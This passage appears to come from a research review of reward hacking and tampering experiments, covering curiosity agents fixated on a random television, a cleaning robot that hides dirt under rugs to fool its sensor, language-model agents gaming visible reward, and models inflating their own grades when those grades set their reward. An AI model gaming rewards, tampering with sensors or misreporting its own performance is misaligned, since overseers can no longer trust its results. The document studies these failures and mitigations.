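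The agents that could earn points from the drug scored worse than agents for which it did nothing. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. The experiment is also a weak test of the theory it was based on. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition under which addiction should emerge. On their 8 by 8 grid, it requires the drug's reward to be more than 55 times a seed's, but the largest ratio they tried was six. The game does not reproduce the dopamine model of addiction behind their theory either, because the drug only gave a larger reward, which an agent can learn to expect.

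*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports a much clearer effect in a simulated three-dimensional world. Agents spent no time at a drug in the ordinary condition, but 63 to 78% of their time there when the researchers turned up an "addiction" setting. Because the researchers built in the attraction, this shows that they could produce drug-seeking deliberately, but not that it arises on its own.

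The noisy-television experiment is closer to Metoyer's. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave agents a curiosity reward equal to the error in their predictions of what they would see next. In a maze of nine rooms, the agents also earned a reward for reaching a goal at the far end. Curiosity normally helped, and agents without it never found the goal. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents couldn't predict the channel, so the action kept producing reward.

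The television greatly slowed learning, but some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. Metoyer's agents almost never recovered, even though they had less to gain from their button, since reward from the needs has a limit and curiosity reward does not. The two experiments cannot be compared directly because they differ in too many ways, including the length of training.

### Hiding dirt from a sensor

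Metoyer's agents could change a need directly. Other experiments keep an agent's true condition separate from the reading of it, so researchers can measure how far they differ.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a cleaning robot on a simulated floor of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot could pick up dirt and carry it to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. Its reward came from a sensor that counted squares that did not look dirty. After 500 training episodes, the sensor read 23 out of a possible 24, but the robot had put no dirt in the bin.

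Covering dirt with a rug does not damage the sensor, which correctly detects no visible dirt. This still counts as tampering under the definition Everitt and colleagues use, because a square under a rug looks clean however much dirt is there.

Osei then subtracted a penalty each time the robot covered dirt or finished an episode still carrying some. The new robot used no rugs and delivered two of the four loads, with the same sensor reading of 23. The penalty covers every way of hiding dirt in this task, because dirt the sensor no longer detects must be in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hold. Few real tasks have possibilities that can be listed so completely. The second robot also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Both robots trained on a single floor layout.

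Most standard test worlds could not show tampering because they calculate reward where the agent cannot reach it. *REALab* (2020) describes a platform that removes this protection by storing feedback in objects inside the simulated world. In the version used in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), agents collect apples in a three-dimensional room, and two blocks record their reward. Bumping one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings.

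### Language models that game a reward

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted older safety tests into text so that language models could play them. In one test, the agent is rewarded for tomato plants that look watered, and it can make every plant look watered by altering its own view, for example with a bucket. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward but 3.4 on the hidden measure of plants actually watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's two scores were identical. The prompts did not explain the goal, so a gap between the scores could reflect confusion as well as gaming.

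In another test, a boat earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction around a track. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, and the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled at a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have earned about 50 on both, so, as in Metoyer's experiment, the models earned less visible reward than they could have.

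The two failures differ in that Metoyer's agents stayed close to random, whereas the language models quickly found a source of reward and stopped exploring. Çağatan and Zhao tried to keep the models' choices varied with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictability. A small bonus changed nothing, and one ten times larger made the models produce nonsense.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward, so its best strategy was to give itself top marks every round, whatever it wrote. In another, it graded itself but received a reward based on its actual accuracy. In a third, it did the tasks without grading itself.

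When Llama-3.1-8B's grades for its own summaries set its reward, it earned about 0.95, but its accuracy, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. Models rewarded by an outside source reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so the models were overconfident even without control of the reward, and that control accounted for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. On film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, the inflation was only about 0.20.

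Mistral-7B inflated its arithmetic grades while still getting about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting caution that separating grades from reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate grades to influence decisions about their deployment.

### Agents with a true body and a noisy sensor

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that forage for food and water on a small grid. Unlike Metoyer's agents, they die if their true hunger or thirst level runs out, and their sensors give them only noisy readings of those levels. They learn by active inference, in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to bring the observations it prefers, such as readings of a full stomach.

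The agents' sensors shared a fixed amount of accuracy. With an even split, each reading was correct 65% of the time, and agents survived 20% of their 60-step trials. When agents instead raised accuracy to 90% for the need they believed most urgent, at the expense of the others, survival rose to 41%. Raising accuracy for the least urgent need made survival worse than an even split did. An agent can therefore benefit from controlling its own sensors when this makes the important readings more accurate. But the designers built in this allocation rule, so the agents did not have to discover that accurate readings were useful.

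In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), the same group added a third need that could kill the agent, oxygen, which falls while the agent is in the water to drink. Agents with evenly accurate sensors survived for an average of 56% of a 120-step episode. Making the reading of the most urgent need more accurate raised this to 83%. Making food or water more desirable as the need for it grew gave 67%, though this improvement was not reliable on the first set of layouts. Doing both gave 94%. The researchers calculated how close each agent came to death from its true levels, so more accurate readings could not by themselves improve that result.

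Neither experiment gave the agents an action that changed a reading without changing the body, but the agents' objective would do little to discourage such an action. In the foraging study, the objective favours readings close to the preferred level and penalises noisy ones. A sensor stuck at "full" would meet both criteria while the agent starved.
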